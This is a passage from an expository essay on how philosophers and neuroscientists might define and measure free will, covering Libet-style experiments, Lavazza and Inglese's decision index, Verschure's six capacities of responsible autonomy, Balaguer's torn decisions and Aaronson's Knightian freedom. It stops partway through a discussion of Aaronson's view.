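Scientists often study something before they can define it. People boiled, froze and weighed water long before anyone knew it was H2O, and they measured temperature when many still thought heat was a fluid. They could not have waited for the correct definitions, because those came out of the research. Perhaps researchers could study free action the same way, starting with clear cases and basing a definition on what those cases have in common.

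The best objection to the argument treats free action as a natural kind. Members of a natural kind behave alike because they share an underlying nature, as samples of water do because of their molecular structure. Oisín Deery (2022) defends a similar approach in his *Introduction* to a journal issue on agency and responsibility. He thinks theories of free will should be judged by empirical findings rather than by our intuitions about what free will requires, so we might discover that free will is different from what we thought.

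Whether that is possible depends on how the term "free will" gets its meaning. Deery describes two conventions. Under a descriptivist convention, the term refers to something only if most of what people assume about free will is true of someone. Under a causal-historical convention, it refers to whatever the clear cases share, provided they share something of the right kind. People may have been wrong about what that is.

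On the first convention, Libet's result threatens free will if people assume that free acts begin consciously and that assumption is central enough. On the second, if the students' movements were clear cases of free action, Libet might have discovered that free actions begin unconsciously. Similarly, when chemists discovered that water was a compound and not an element, as people had long believed, nobody concluded that water did not exist. The natural-kind approach therefore lets research begin without a definition, but it gives the sceptic little help because it makes it harder to conclude from that research that free will does not exist.

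For the approach to work, researchers would have to agree on enough clear cases of free and unfree action. They would then have to find a property that the free cases share and the unfree ones lack, and that explains other differences between them. Finally, they would have to use this property to decide the disputed cases, and accept the answers even when they were surprising.

Researchers may not even agree on which cases are clear. Early chemists who disagreed about the nature of water could still point to the same bucket. Libet took a wrist movement that people make for no particular reason as a good example of a voluntary act, while Schlosser and Asma look to acts that people do for reasons. A free will sceptic may not accept any act as free. Researchers could begin with differences they all recognise, such as that between Ruth handing in the wallet and a person having a seizure. That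 would help them find out what control consists of, but it wouldn't answer the sceptic, who accepts that Ruth has more control and denies only that she has enough for free will.

The clear cases of free action might also share no single nature. Jewellers used the word "jade" for centuries before mineralogists found that it covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Research could similarly find one brain process behind resisting temptation and another behind planning a career.

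People can also agree on the examples of something and be wrong that it exists. In the seventeenth century, many people agreed about which of their neighbours were witches. We say that there were no witches, rather than that witches were ordinary women without magical powers, because magical powers were too important to the idea. A defender of the natural-kind approach has to explain why free will is more like water than like witches, and brain recordings cannot settle whether it is.

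The philosophers Deery discusses disagree about how to choose. Shaun Nichols thinks the term "free will" is ambiguous, so we may say that free will exists in some contexts and deny it in others, depending on our practical interests. Gregg Caruso objects that, on Nichols's own assumptions, this view amounts to denying that free will exists. Deery rejects the objection. Kelly McCormick thinks the choice should depend on which moral concern matters more. People who want to drop the idea of free will worry that blame and punishment harm people who do not deserve it, while people who want to keep it worry that not holding wrongdoers responsible would fail their victims. McCormick thinks the concern for victims should carry more weight.

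The natural-kind objection shows that researchers can start with rough examples of free will and improve their definition as they learn more. But to conclude that people have free will or lack it, they still need an assumption about what makes the term apply. The disagreement among Nichols, Caruso and McCormick shows that this assumption may be partly moral.

### The consortium's two questions

In 2019, a group of philosophers and neuroscientists began a joint project that divides the work much as the argument suggests. The philosophers mainly address what free will requires, and the neuroscientists mainly address whether people meet those requirements. The Neurophilosophy of Free Will Consortium's *About Us* justifies the collaboration on the grounds that philosophers can no longer ignore the findings about decision and action, and that neuroscientists cannot make lasting progress without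 understanding the conceptual issues. The John Templeton Foundation and the Fetzer Institute have funded the research.

The group has not produced one agreed definition. In *Free Will: Philosophers and Neuroscientists in Conversation*, a 2022 book edited by Uri Maoz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, members of each discipline answer questions from the other. Pamela Hieronymi's chapter, *What is a Will?*, answers a question from the neuroscientists. She says that we could call a will the capacity for choice, or for voluntary or intentional action, but that this would only spread the controversy to the words "choice", "voluntary" and "intentional". If she is right, the philosophical work may be hard to finish before the experiments begin, since each definition uses terms that may need defining too. The work is still useful, because a neuroscientist can measure an intention only after deciding what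 counts as one. Several members of the group helped write a paper on that question, *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani and colleagues, 2023).

Other work from the group treats freedom as a matter of degree. *Free will without consciousness?* (Mudrik, Gur Arie and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which influences people were unaware of seemed to affect their decisions. It argues that these effects can show how free will is limited in particular circumstances but do not threaten it in general. An experiment might therefore show that a decision was less free without showing that it was unfree. This makes part of the dispute testable, but only for people who accept that freedom comes in degrees and that unconscious influences reduce it.

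In Scientific American, Schurger, Roskies and Maoz, who have all taken part in the consortium's work, define a narrower concept, "conscious free will", as our conscious decisions determining our actions. They say that disproving it would require clear evidence that people settle on a decision without being aware of it. Predictions as weak as those of Haynes and his colleagues would not be enough, because they might reflect only a leaning towards one option, and anything short of nearly perfect prediction may be ambiguous.

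They also argue that the standard of evidence should be high because wrongly denying free will does serious harm. They mention letters from people distressed to read that free will is an illusion. But wrongly affirming free will could also do serious harm if courts punish people who do not deserve it, and the three do not weigh these harms against each other. How much evidence is enough therefore depends partly on a moral judgement.

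Their definition gives experimenters something to look for. Evidence that people regularly settle important decisions before becoming aware of them would count strongly against conscious free will. But someone who thinks freedom requires only the ability to respond to reasons could accept that finding and ask whether the unconscious decisions changed when the reasons did.

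## Defining free will as measurable abilities of control

Many compatibilists think free will consists of abilities such as changing one's choices when the reasons change. People have these abilities in different degrees. Adults usually have more control than children, and a rested driver has more than an exhausted one. If free will is a set of such abilities, psychologists can test for it in experiments, much as they test memory, without knowing whether determinism is true or whether a readiness potential came before a conscious intention.

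### Reasons-responsiveness as a test

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed an influential account of reasons-responsiveness in their book *Responsibility and Control*. They distinguish guidance control from regulative control. *Operationalizing and Measuring (a Kind of) Free Will (and Responsibility)* (Lavazza and Inglese, 2015) illustrates the difference with a driver who turns right in a car that a fault prevents from turning left. The driver has guidance control because she uses her skills to steer the car where she wants, but she lacks regulative control, which also requires the power to do otherwise. Fischer and Ravizza think guidance control is enough for moral responsibility. They rely on cases like that of Donald, who voted as he wanted, although Ms White would have stopped him from voting any other way.

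Guidance control requires that the person's own decision-making process produce the action, and that this process respond to reasons. The person's recognition of reasons must form a pattern that an observer could understand. Someone who sees a £50 fine, but not a £100 fine, as a reason not to park on the pavement has no such pattern. Fischer and Ravizza set a weaker requirement for acting on reasons. There need only be some situation in which the person would have a good reason to do otherwise and would do otherwise for that reason.

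An experimenter could turn this into a procedure:

1. Choose a decision that the person faces again and again.
2. On some occasions, add a good reason to change course.
3. On other occasions, change a detail that gives no reason either way.
4. Record whether the person notices the reason and whether the choice changes.

Step 3 is there because a person who switches at random will sometimes switch just after a good reason appears. This procedure compares choices people make when they have different reasons, whereas Haggard compared chosen skips with instructed ones.

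In an invented example, Clara and Felix each play 40 sessions on a betting machine. Partway through 20 of the sessions, a message gives them a good reason to stop, such as worse odds. In the other 20, only the background colour changes. Afterwards the experimenter asks what, if anything, counted in favour of stopping.

| Invented results | Clara | Felix |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the reason to stop | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
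| Stopped after a good reason | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Stopped after a colour change | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

Clara and Felix recognise reasons about equally well, but Clara acts on them far more often. She stops 80 per cent of the time for a good reason and 5 per cent of the time for a colour change. Felix stops 25 per cent of the time for a good reason and 20 per cent for a colour change, a difference of one session that could easily be chance. He seems to know when he should stop but to carry on anyway.

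These figures don't settle whether Felix has free will at the machine. If even one of his five stops happened because of the reason, he may meet Fischer and Ravizza's condition. They hold that a process that can respond to one good reason to do otherwise can respond to others. Many people find this too generous, since it would also be met by someone whose fear of open spaces is so severe that only a fire would drive them out of the house. On a graded view, Felix has less free will at the machine than Clara. He would have none there if no reason, however strong, affected what he did, although he might still respond to reasons when deciding what to cook.

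The procedure also doesn't test whether the process is the person's own, which is half of guidance control. If a secretly implanted device made Clara's choices for her and weighed reasons well, her results could look just as good.

### Lavazza and Inglese's index

Lavazza and Inglese want to give courts something more objective than a psychiatrist's judgement of whether a defendant could control what they did. They define free will in terms of capacity, meaning a repertoire of general skills that a person can use without consciously controlling them from moment to moment. Libet's result therefore does not count against free will as they define it, because a skilled decision-maker may start many actions unconsciously.

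They propose to measure capacity with tests that neuropsychologists already use to detect problems with planning, attention and self-control. The main ones are these:

| Test | What the person does | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Raven's Coloured Progressive Matrices | Chooses the missing piece of a pattern | Logical reasoning |
| Trail Making Test | Joins numbers and letters in alternating order, as fast as possible | Switching attention |
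| Stroop Test | Names the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour | Holding back an automatic response |
| Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | Works out from feedback how to match cards | Changing strategy |
| Weigl's Color-Form Sorting Test | Sorts coloured shapes, then sorts them again by another criterion | Problem-solving |
| Simplified London Tower Test | Moves beads between pegs to reach a set arrangement | Planning |
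| Digit Span Backward | Repeats a list of numbers in reverse | Working memory |
| Verbal Judgment Task | Explains proverbs and spots absurdities | Verbal reasoning |

Three supplementary tests cover estimation, gambling and stopping a response. In the gambling test, a person draws cards from four decks, some of which lose money in the long run. After 40 or 50 draws, most healthy people draw mainly from the good decks. Patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, have the same problem as Felix. They keep returning to the bad decks, sometimes even though they know they are losing.

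The examiner corrects each raw score for age and education and converts it to a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 0 is below the cut-off for normal performance, 1 is borderline, and 4 is average or better. The overall result, which Lavazza and Inglese call a Decisional Quotient, is the person's most common score. A person who mostly scores 0 shows an "inability in dealing with decision-making tasks", which is the closest result on the index to an absence of free will. If the scores vary widely and include any 0s or 1s, the person counts as severely limited in at least some areas, even if several other scores are good.

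Correcting for age makes less sense in a measure of free will than in medical diagnosis. Doctors correct for age because a result that is normal at 80 may be a sign of disease at 30. But if an old man struggles to hold back an impulse, the fact that most people his age struggle too doesn't give him more control over it.

Lavazza and Inglese hope the index will help separate offenders whom courts should punish from those who need help to recover as much free will as they can. They do not want courts to pardon everyone with a low score. They also admit that the index measures general ability under laboratory conditions, while legal responsibility depends on the defendant's state at the time of the crime.

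Defendants might also do badly on the tests on purpose. Brain measurements would be harder to fake, but Lavazza and Inglese reject them as a replacement because nobody can reliably match test performance to activity in particular brain areas. They doubt that this is possible even in principle. In a 2016 paper, Lavazza suggested using the index to guide a search for the brain activity behind these abilities. This would reverse the usual order, in which researchers find a brain signal first and then argue about what it means for free will.

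Neuropsychologists have used the individual tests for years, but Lavazza and Inglese report no results for the combined index. Nobody yet knows whether it gives stable scores, or whether people with low scores are, in everyday life, less responsive to reasons.

### Five conditions for a free act

A person can have an ability and fail to use it. Ruth might score 4 on every test and still snap at a colleague without thinking. Lavazza (2017), in *A Pragmatic and Empirical Approach to Free Will*, therefore keeps the index as a measure of potential and adds conditions that a particular act must meet to count as free.

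Three of the five conditions are from his 2016 list: the ability to do otherwise, control over one's choices and responsiveness to reasons. He now adds that other people must be able to recognise the reasons as reasons, because introspection often misleads us about why we acted. The fourth condition is time. An act decided on or carried out very quickly does not count as free, because unexamined motives may be driving it. The fifth is a rough awareness of what psychologists have found about automatic behaviour and priming, in which a cue people pay no attention to influences what they do. Someone who knows about such influences can sometimes guard against them.

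Lavazza's example is a politician who faces an unexpected question on a delicate subject and chooses each word with care. Education, temperament and the situation all shape the answer, but Lavazza thinks the politician consciously controls it and is free to that extent.

The two new conditions are strict. An honest person who returns a wallet almost without thinking would fail the fourth, though a virtue ethicist could count the act as free. The fifth, taken literally, rules out everyone who lived before psychologists studied priming. A more plausible condition would require only that a person could correct for an influence once someone had pointed it out, which an experimenter could test.

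On this account, an act that fails any of the five conditions is not free. Lavazza proposes tests for the general ability but not for the conditions themselves, and he says the whole approach still needs testing.

### Free will as a trait that varies

In *Neurocognitive free will*, the psychologist Hills (2019) starts from the puzzle that a free person must be able to break with their past and yet act on a will that the past has formed. Hills thinks four abilities make this possible. People can make their behaviour less predictable when that is useful, and adjust how unpredictable it is to suit their goals. They can deliberate by searching through memories and imagined futures, and through this deliberation they build up a sense of who they are.

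Suppose someone is making coffee and finds no milk. The person keeps the main goal fixed but thinks more widely about ways to reach it, such as going to the shop or drinking the coffee black. Their thoughts must range widely enough to find an alternative, but not so widely that the person forgets the coffee. Hills describes this as a trade-off between freedom and will.

Some of Hills's evidence comes from experiments in which people try to produce random sequences of numbers. Their sequences become more predictable when they do a demanding memory task at the same time, are under time pressure, or have damage to brain areas involved in executive control. Hills concludes that conscious effort helps people to be unpredictable. Another possible explanation is that people need to remember what they have just said to produce a random-looking sequence, and the memory task interferes with that.

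Other evidence concerns deliberation. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, cells in its hippocampus that normally mark its location become active in sequence, as if the rat were running down one path and then the other. People with damage to the hippocampus have difficulty imagining future events. Hills predicts that such damage also weakens a person's sense of self, and some patients report this.

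Hills reviews other people's experiments and presents no new data. He doesn't set a threshold below which a person lacks free will, though he says someone at either extreme of the trade-off would lack either freedom or will. He also says healthy people always make the choice most consistent with their identity, because they construct that identity as they deliberate. It would be hard for any result to contradict this claim. If a woman resolves to give up smoking and lights a cigarette an hour later, her choice counts as consistent with her identity, but so would choosing not to smoke.

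Racine (2017), in *A Proposal for a Scientifically-Informed and Instrumentalist Account of Free Will*, also treats free will as something that can increase or decrease. He defines it as a basic ability to envision options and choose between them. A prisoner can have this ability without the freedom to act on the choice. Racine's account is instrumentalist, meaning he judges a concept by how well it helps people explain and guide what they do. He therefore wants researchers to study what strengthens or weakens free will instead of asking whether it exists. For example, completing something one set out to do may strengthen it, while addiction or depression may weaken it.

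Most of the experiments Racine cites concern people's beliefs about free will rather than their abilities of control. In one, people who had read a text that encouraged belief in determinism were more likely to cheat on a task. In another, people who had read a text against free will had smaller readiness potentials. Racine also cites a finding that a strong urge to urinate "decreases" free will, but that study measured belief in free will. A belief can change while the ability stays the same, just as someone can lose confidence in their driving and still drive as well. The cheating result is also uncertain, because several later attempts to reproduce it failed.

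Racine would reply that the concept of free will comes from people's sense of acting, so that sense can't be a side issue. But he also accepts that science may correct us when we attribute free will to someone with a severe impairment. That correction requires a measure of the ability that doesn't depend on how free the person feels. Racine collects no data for such a measure, and since he sets aside whether free will exists, he names no result that would show that it is absent.

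### Verschure's six capacities

Paul Verschure, a professor of psychobiology in Elche, Spain, published the most detailed proposal in two papers in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* in November 2026. In one of them, *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, he argues that free will is a "graded control achievement" that evolved because animals had to deal with other animals whose intentions they could not see. He calls it responsible autonomy and divides it into six capacities, all of which he considers necessary.

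*Un nuevo método permite medir el libre albedrío de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), a news article from RUVID, a network of Valencian universities, illustrates them with a person who finds a lost wallet while running to work.

| Capacity | What it involves | The person with the wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Active decoupling | Thinking beyond what is in front of one | Imagines the owner discovering the loss |
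| Endogenous drive | Acting from one's own needs and goals | Considers whether returning it will make them late |
| Leeway | Generating different courses of action | Thinks of finding the owner, going to the police or posting a notice |
| Normative self-governance | Working out what others expect and restraining oneself | Holds back from breaking social norms |
| Diachronic integrity | Keeping to commitments and values over time | Acts in line with a history of honesty |
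| Experiential ownership | Experiencing thoughts and actions as one's own | Recognises that they are the one deciding |

Verschure (2026), in *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems*, turns the capacities into a mathematical model. The agent generates possible courses of action, compares them and selects one. It carries out the selected course only if that course passes three checks. The parts of the plan must fit together, the agent's past predictions about similar plans must have been reliable, and the plan must be attractive enough to outweigh any conflict about it. The third check is:

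|A| ≥ θ₀ + ηC

A is the net strength of the agent's drive for or against the plan, and ranges from −1 to 1. C is the amount of conflict, θ₀ is a basic threshold, and η sets how much conflict raises it. In an invented example, θ₀ is 0.3, η is 0.5, and Ruth's drive to hand in the wallet is 0.5. If she feels little conflict (C = 0.2), the threshold is 0.4 and she acts. If she badly needs the money (C = 0.8), the threshold rises to 0.7 and she keeps considering her options.

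Diachronic integrity has a formula too:

T = (J / Jmax) × ((B₀ − B) / B₀) × K

J is the number of steps the agent thinks ahead, and Jmax is the most it can manage. B₀ and B measure how evenly its deliberation is spread over the options at the start and at the end. K measures how coherent the deliberation stays. In another invented example, someone who thinks 6 steps ahead out of a possible 10, narrows the spread from 0.8 to 0.2 and stays fairly coherent (K = 0.9) scores 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.41.

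If the agent starts with only one option, B₀ is zero and Verschure sets the integrity score to zero as well. So if Ruth thinks only of handing the wallet in at the station, she scores zero for both leeway and integrity, however honest she is. Verschure can say that she showed no integrity in his technical sense because she had no alternatives to narrow down. But if someone who never considers stealing gets the lowest score, the measure doesn't closely match what people mean by integrity, and it may not match what they mean by free will either.

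Verschure also disagrees with Hills about randomness. In Verschure's model, the agent generates alternatives deterministically, from its own history and needs. He argues that random variation would only make the outcome a matter of luck. An experiment showing that people use random noise to come up with options would support Hills's account and count against Verschure's, although both treat free will as a matter of degree.

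The Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy (ESRA), a proposed set of tests based on the model, would interfere with an agent and check whether the relevant internal quantity changes before the behaviour does. This is meant to distinguish an agent that has a capacity from one that only behaves as if it did. Because all six capacities are necessary, an agent that completely lacked one would not have responsible autonomy.

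Verschure's underlying theory is more than thirty years old, and he counts over 370 studies derived from it, including work with robots, animals and patients. In one study he cites, stroke patients still experienced the movements of a weakened arm as fully their own when experimenters enhanced those movements in line with the patients' intentions. In the abstract of a 2019 talk, Verschure promised preliminary data on volition from epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. Such studies can support parts of the theory, but they don't show that the six capacities together amount to free will, and ESRA itself remains a proposal.

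Verschure designed ESRA for machines as well as people. The Turing test measures whether a machine can pass for a human, while ESRA would examine the processes behind the machine's behaviour and separately score the safety limits that its deployer must impose. Verschure also requires an agent to act from its own needs and not for a reward that someone else supplies, which looks hard for a system trained with rewards to do. The philosopher Frank Martela uses a less demanding definition. He argued in 2025 that some agents built on language models already have functional free will, because we can best explain their behaviour by treating them as having goals, real alternatives and control over their choices. Noble and Noble, in *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*, argue that artificial intelligence as people currently conceive it is in no danger of becoming a responsible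 agent. Even if people agreed on how a language-model agent works, it could have free will by Martela's definition but not by Verschure's.

### Objections to the measures

Much of what Lavazza and Inglese's tests measure is what psychologists call executive function. Adding up the scores and calling the total free will does not change what the tests measure. Lavazza expects this objection from Sam Harris, who would say that the index measures something real, but not freedom. Lavazza replies by drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who sees freedom as a reliable, though imperfect, ability to adjust one's choices to changes that matter. Warnings, threats and promises work only on people with this ability, so Dennett thinks it makes sense to reward and punish those who have it.

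That reply suggests that researchers could check the index by scoring a group of offenders on it, giving them all the same clear warning, and seeing whether those with higher scores are more likely to change their behaviour. If they weren't, the index would fail by Dennett's standard.

Even a good result would leave open whether a person's decisions are their own. A man whom a cult has trained since childhood to obey its leader could get top marks on every test if he plans well, resists distraction and holds back his impulses in order to carry out the leader's wishes. Fischer and Ravizza can reply that the decision-making process must be the person's own, but the index doesn't test for that. Verschure's experiential ownership wouldn't help much either, since the man may feel that his obedience is entirely his own.

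A court can use a measure that comes in degrees only if it has a cut-off, which Lavazza says convention would set. Most of the tests already have one, but it shows only how unusual a score is. More test results won't settle whether someone with that score deserves blame. Drink-driving laws have a similar problem. In 2014 Scotland lowered its alcohol limit for drivers while England kept the old one, though alcohol affects drivers the same way in both places. The two countries had weighed safety against other interests differently.

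Defenders can reply that courts already decide who was capable of controlling themselves, often without stating any standard. A published cut-off would at least let people see the standard and argue about it. That is a good argument for using a cut-off in court. But if moving it from 1 to 2 can change a defendant's status from having free will to lacking it, then the result for people near the cut-off depends on a moral choice as well as on their abilities.

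Incompatibilists make the deeper complaint that these proposals change the subject. They accept that some people plan better than others or have more self-control, but they want to know whether anyone could have done otherwise with the past and the laws of nature exactly as they were. Scores on the Stroop Test don't bear on that question. William James called compatibilism a "quagmire of evasion" for a similar reason. Verschure quotes the phrase against Dennett and says that his own theory makes compatibilism unnecessary. But the agents in Verschure's theory generate and choose their options deterministically, so incompatibilists will make the same complaint about it.

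Lavazza and Inglese largely concede the point. They don't think Fischer and Ravizza's compatibilism can withstand the criticism of hard determinists, who hold that determinism is true and rules out free will. That is why the title of their paper refers to measuring only "a kind of" free will, the kind needed for courts and everyday morality. Hard determinists will answer that courts need more than this to punish people because they deserve it. But they could still use the index to decide which offenders would benefit from treatment. Both sides could accept that Felix's score is 1 and that he needs help to stop gambling, and still disagree about whether he deserves to be punished for stealing to pay for it.

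## Defining free will as undetermined or unpredictable choice

The incompatibilists' question is partly about physics and the brain, so some writers have defined free will as something physicists or neuroscientists could discover we lack.

### Balaguer's torn decisions

Balaguer (2019), in *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism*, stipulates a kind of freedom that determinism would rule out and asks whether people have it. He sets aside the question of what "free will" really means, which he thinks is only about words.

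Most actions, such as taking the 43rd step of a walk through a park, are irrelevant to this question because nobody consciously decides to do them. Even some conscious decisions are better determined. Suppose a woman hates her city and her job, and her dream employer offers her three times the pay in the city where she wants to live. All her reasons favour accepting, so a real chance of her refusing anyway would not make her any freer.

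Now suppose that she loves her city, her present job is tolerable, and the dream job is in a city she hates. After thinking about it for a week, she still cannot say which option is better, but the deadline arrives and she decides anyway. Balaguer calls this a torn decision, in which the reasons for several options seem equally strong and the person settles on one without resolving the conflict. People make small torn decisions many times a day, such as choosing between cereal and yogurt. Taking one of ten identical cans of soup from a shelf is not a torn decision, because the shopper doesn't feel torn.

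Balaguer defines torn decisions by how they feel, so people know from experience that they make them, but not whether those decisions are undetermined in his sense. A torn decision is undetermined in this sense only if the options have roughly equal probabilities at the moment of choice, given the complete state of the universe and all the laws of nature, and nothing else significantly influences which option is chosen. It can still be settled in advance that the woman will decide before the deadline, that she will choose one of these two jobs, and that the odds are even. Only her choice between the two jobs has to be open. If an unnoticed mood had shifted the odds to 80:20, her decision would be only partly undetermined.

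Libertarianism requires only that some torn decisions meet this standard. Balaguer assumes that decisions are physical events in the brain, so whether any torn decisions meet the standard is an empirical question. He thinks we have no good reason to believe either answer.

He argues that Libet's results don't change this, because nobody has shown that the readiness potential affects which option a person chooses. It might be part of a process that makes a decision happen without influencing its outcome. In the job example, a build-up of brain activity could lead the woman to decide now rather than in ten minutes, without determining which job she takes.

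The experiments by Haynes and his colleagues are harder to answer in this way, because the early brain activity carried information about which of two buttons a person would press. Balaguer suggests that some participants had unconsciously formed a plan. If someone tells you to pick the number 1 or 2, but to wait a minute first, you may find you have already thought of 2. The early activity was in regions associated with storing plans. He doubts that it was the start of the decision itself, because it came seven to ten seconds before the reported decision and people can decide in under half a second.

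His explanation fits the modest accuracy of the predictions. If a fifth of the choices followed unconscious plans and the rest were 50:50, the best possible predictor would be right 60 per cent of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), which is about what the researchers found. But the best accuracy would also be 60 per cent if unconscious activity had tilted every choice to 60:40, in which case no choice would have been wholly undetermined. Overall accuracy is therefore not enough to tell which happened. Choosing between two buttons is also more like choosing between cans of soup than between jobs, so the experiment may not have tested torn decisions.

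Balaguer describes a result that would count against his view. Neuroscientists can't yet locate torn decisions in the brain and observe them. If they could, and they found that unconscious events influenced the outcome of every decision in a large random sample, it would be rational to conclude that people lack this kind of freedom.

### Could neuroscientists find that decisions are determined?

Fischborn argues that neuroscientists could refute libertarianism by finding laws of local determination, without showing that the whole universe is deterministic. One such law might be that whenever a certain pattern of activity occurs in someone's brain, that person decides to press a button. If the pattern occurred and the person had no control over it, they could not have chosen otherwise.

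Libet's experiment could not have established a law like this, because he had recordings only from trials that ended in a movement. Fischborn suggests that experimenters might induce the activity, check whether the decision always follows, and compare the results with trials without intervention.

In comments published with the paper, Adina Roskies and Eddy Nahmias agree that existing experiments do not refute libertarianism, but they doubt that later ones could. Roskies argues that neuroscientists might show that neuron D fires whenever neurons A, B and C do, but a circuit that small does not amount to a decision. Any system large enough to produce a decision has so many connections that a stray thought, a sound or mere noise could change the outcome, and nobody could know enough about it to establish a law without exceptions. She adds that a decision can be free even if it later becomes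 irreversible. A driver who accelerates through a yellow light soon can no longer stop, but she may still have decided freely to go through.

Nahmias points out that different patterns of brain activity can underlie the same decision in different people, or in one person at different times. The exact pattern behind a complex decision will probably never occur twice, which leaves little for a law to generalise over. He also questions whether local determination would matter. The Consequence Argument relies on the premise that nobody has any control over the distant past, which is much less convincing when applied to the past few seconds. For example, a participant's brain may be preparing a button press because she agreed a little earlier to press buttons.

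Fischborn replies that neuroscientists themselves discovered the brain's complexity. If that complexity makes local laws unlikely, then neuroscience, unlike astronomy, does bear on whether decisions are determined. The reply is fair because Roskies and Nahmias mostly give reasons to expect that neuroscientists will not find such laws, while Fischborn claims only that they could in principle. He says less about Nahmias's point on control. He stipulates that the determining activity must be outside the person's control, but neuroscientists cannot establish this from brain recordings alone.

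Fischborn concedes that a few local laws would count less against some libertarian views than others. Some libertarians, such as Roderick Chisholm, require every free act to come from a choice that could have gone otherwise, so each local law would show that some acts are not free. Robert Kane requires this only of occasional "self-forming actions", which shape a person's character. On his view, later acts can be free even if that character determines them. Roskies points out that if self-forming actions are rare, finding that some other decisions are determined is hardly evidence against them. Fischborn accepts this and proposes a stronger hypothesis, that every choice is preceded by a type of brain event that always leads to that choice. He thinks discovering enough local laws could support it.

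Refuting Balaguer's version might be easier. He needs some torn decisions in which nothing hidden affects the outcome, so if researchers found an unconscious influence in every torn decision they examined, that would count against him even if the influence only changed the odds. Statistical influences are much easier to find than laws without exceptions, so the brain's complexity is less of an obstacle here than Roskies and Nahmias suggest. Researchers would still have to generalise from a sample to all torn decisions.

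The philosopher László Bernáth draws a similar line between libertarian views. According to Feltz, Missal and Sims (2020), in *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience*, he thinks Libet-style experiments can count against libertarians who treat all decisions alike, but not against those who restrict free decisions to kinds that existing experiments don't test, though he suggests ways to modify the experiments. Such a restriction could be an excuse for avoiding the evidence, but Balaguer's has independent support, because people have no obvious reason to want their easy decisions to be undetermined.

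### Chance or control?

Suppose researchers found that the woman's choice of job was undetermined, with even odds. If the moment before her decision were replayed many times, she would take the new job in about half the replays and stay in the rest. Her reasons, character and thoughts up to that moment would be the same each time, so nothing about her would explain why she took the job in one replay and stayed in another. The difference looks like luck, and this is known as the luck objection to libertarianism.

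Balaguer's definition requires a free decision to be both undetermined and non-random, where non-random means roughly that the person controls the decision or is its author. The indeterminism must also help to make the decision non-random. Suppose someone's reasons had a 0.999999 probability of producing her choice. Her choice would be undetermined, but the one-in-a-million chance that her reasons would not produce it would contribute nothing to her freedom.

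Balaguer replies to the objection by looking more closely at which event is undetermined. Imagine someone torn between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. If the outcome is open, some undetermined event must settle which one the person chooses. Balaguer argues that if nothing before the choice settles it, this event is the conscious decision itself, not an earlier random flicker in the brain that pushes the person one way. The person's reasons were tied, so anything that determined the outcome would have come from outside those reasons. On this view, indeterminism protects the person's control by keeping other influences from determining the choice.

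This answers the picture of a random flicker well, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about replays. Keeping other influences out shows that nothing else controlled the choice, but not that the woman did. Nothing else controls the decay of a radioactive atom, and the atom doesn't control it either. Many libertarians follow Kane in also requiring that the person would have been in control whichever way the choice went. The woman had reasons for both jobs, so she would have made either choice for her own reasons. Those reasons explain why she took the new job, though not why she took it instead of staying.

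No brain recording would settle this dispute. Showing that every decision was determined would refute libertarianism, but showing that torn decisions have exactly even odds would confirm only the empirical half of Balaguer's view, because inferring that an undetermined choice is also controlled requires a further philosophical premise.

### Aaronson's prediction game

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson agrees that ordinary randomness cannot make anyone free. He imagines a robot that makes choices using random numbers from decaying atoms. If an engineer replaced the atoms with a program that produced random-looking numbers, it would be odd to say that the robot had lost its free will.

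Aaronson proposes a stronger kind of unpredictability, which he calls Knightian freedom after the economist Frank Knight. Almost everyone would give a probability of one half that the last digit of the Dow Jones average will be even three weeks from now, but people cannot agree on the odds that humans will contact an alien civilisation within 500 years. A person has Knightian freedom if even the odds of what she will do are uncertain in this way to any predictor that the laws of physics allow and that leaves her intact.

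He does not equate Knightian freedom with free will, which also requires that a choice be "willed by you". He considers that requirement beyond science, because a sceptic could always claim that God or a demon had made the choice. But he tends to see Knightian freedom as necessary for free will, so on that view, finding it absent would count against free will.

To make the idea precise, he describes a kind of prediction game:

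1. The predictor studies a person by any permitted method, such as interviews, brain scans or even tiny robots in the brain. Killing the person or replacing neurons with microchips is against the rules.
2. The predictor receives a copy of what the person sees and hears, along with other measurable inputs such as hormone levels.
3. After some period of study, the predictor must commit to a rule that gives the probability of each thing the person might do, for any future inputs.
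4. The forecast succeeds if its probabilities are close enough to the true ones, meaning those that a being with complete knowledge of the person's physical state and surroundings would give.

The distance between the two sets of probabilities is half the sum of the differences between them:

distance = ½ Σ |p − q|

Here p is the forecast probability of an outcome and q is its true probability. Suppose the predictor gives Ruth a 70 per cent chance of handing in the wallet and a 30 per cent chance of keeping it. The true probabilities are 75 and 25 per cent. The distance is ½ × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05. If the permitted error is 0.1, the predictor wins.

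Aaronson applies the definition to a class of systems, such as all human beings. The class is mechanistic if, however small the permitted error, some predictor could succeed with every member after enough study. Otherwise it is free. Oddly, if every predictor failed with even one person, all of humanity would count as free. The definition also doesn't limit how long a predictor can study, and Aaronson admits that one that needed 10¹⁰⁰ years would hardly threaten anyone's freedom.

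Aaronson and Balaguer agree that the question is empirical, but they would disagree about particular people, such as someone whose torn decisions have exactly even odds and whose other behaviour is easy to forecast. Balaguer would count her torn decisions as free. But a predictor who said "fifty-fifty" each time would win Aaronson's prediction game, so she would not have Knightian freedom.

Quantum mechanics gives exact probabilities for anything whose starting state is known, so Aaronson suggests that Knightian uncertainty could come from starting states that may be unknowable. No physical process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state (the No-Cloning Theorem), and measuring the state reveals only a little about it and destroys the rest. Some particles might therefore carry states from the early universe that nobody could ever learn. Aaronson calls these "freebits". A photon in such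 a state might disturb a few molecules near a neuron and cause the neuron to fire, and chaotic activity in the brain might then amplify that small change into a different decision. The microscopic past could even determine the decision, as long as no predictor could learn the necessary facts about that past.

Several discoveries would count against this picture:

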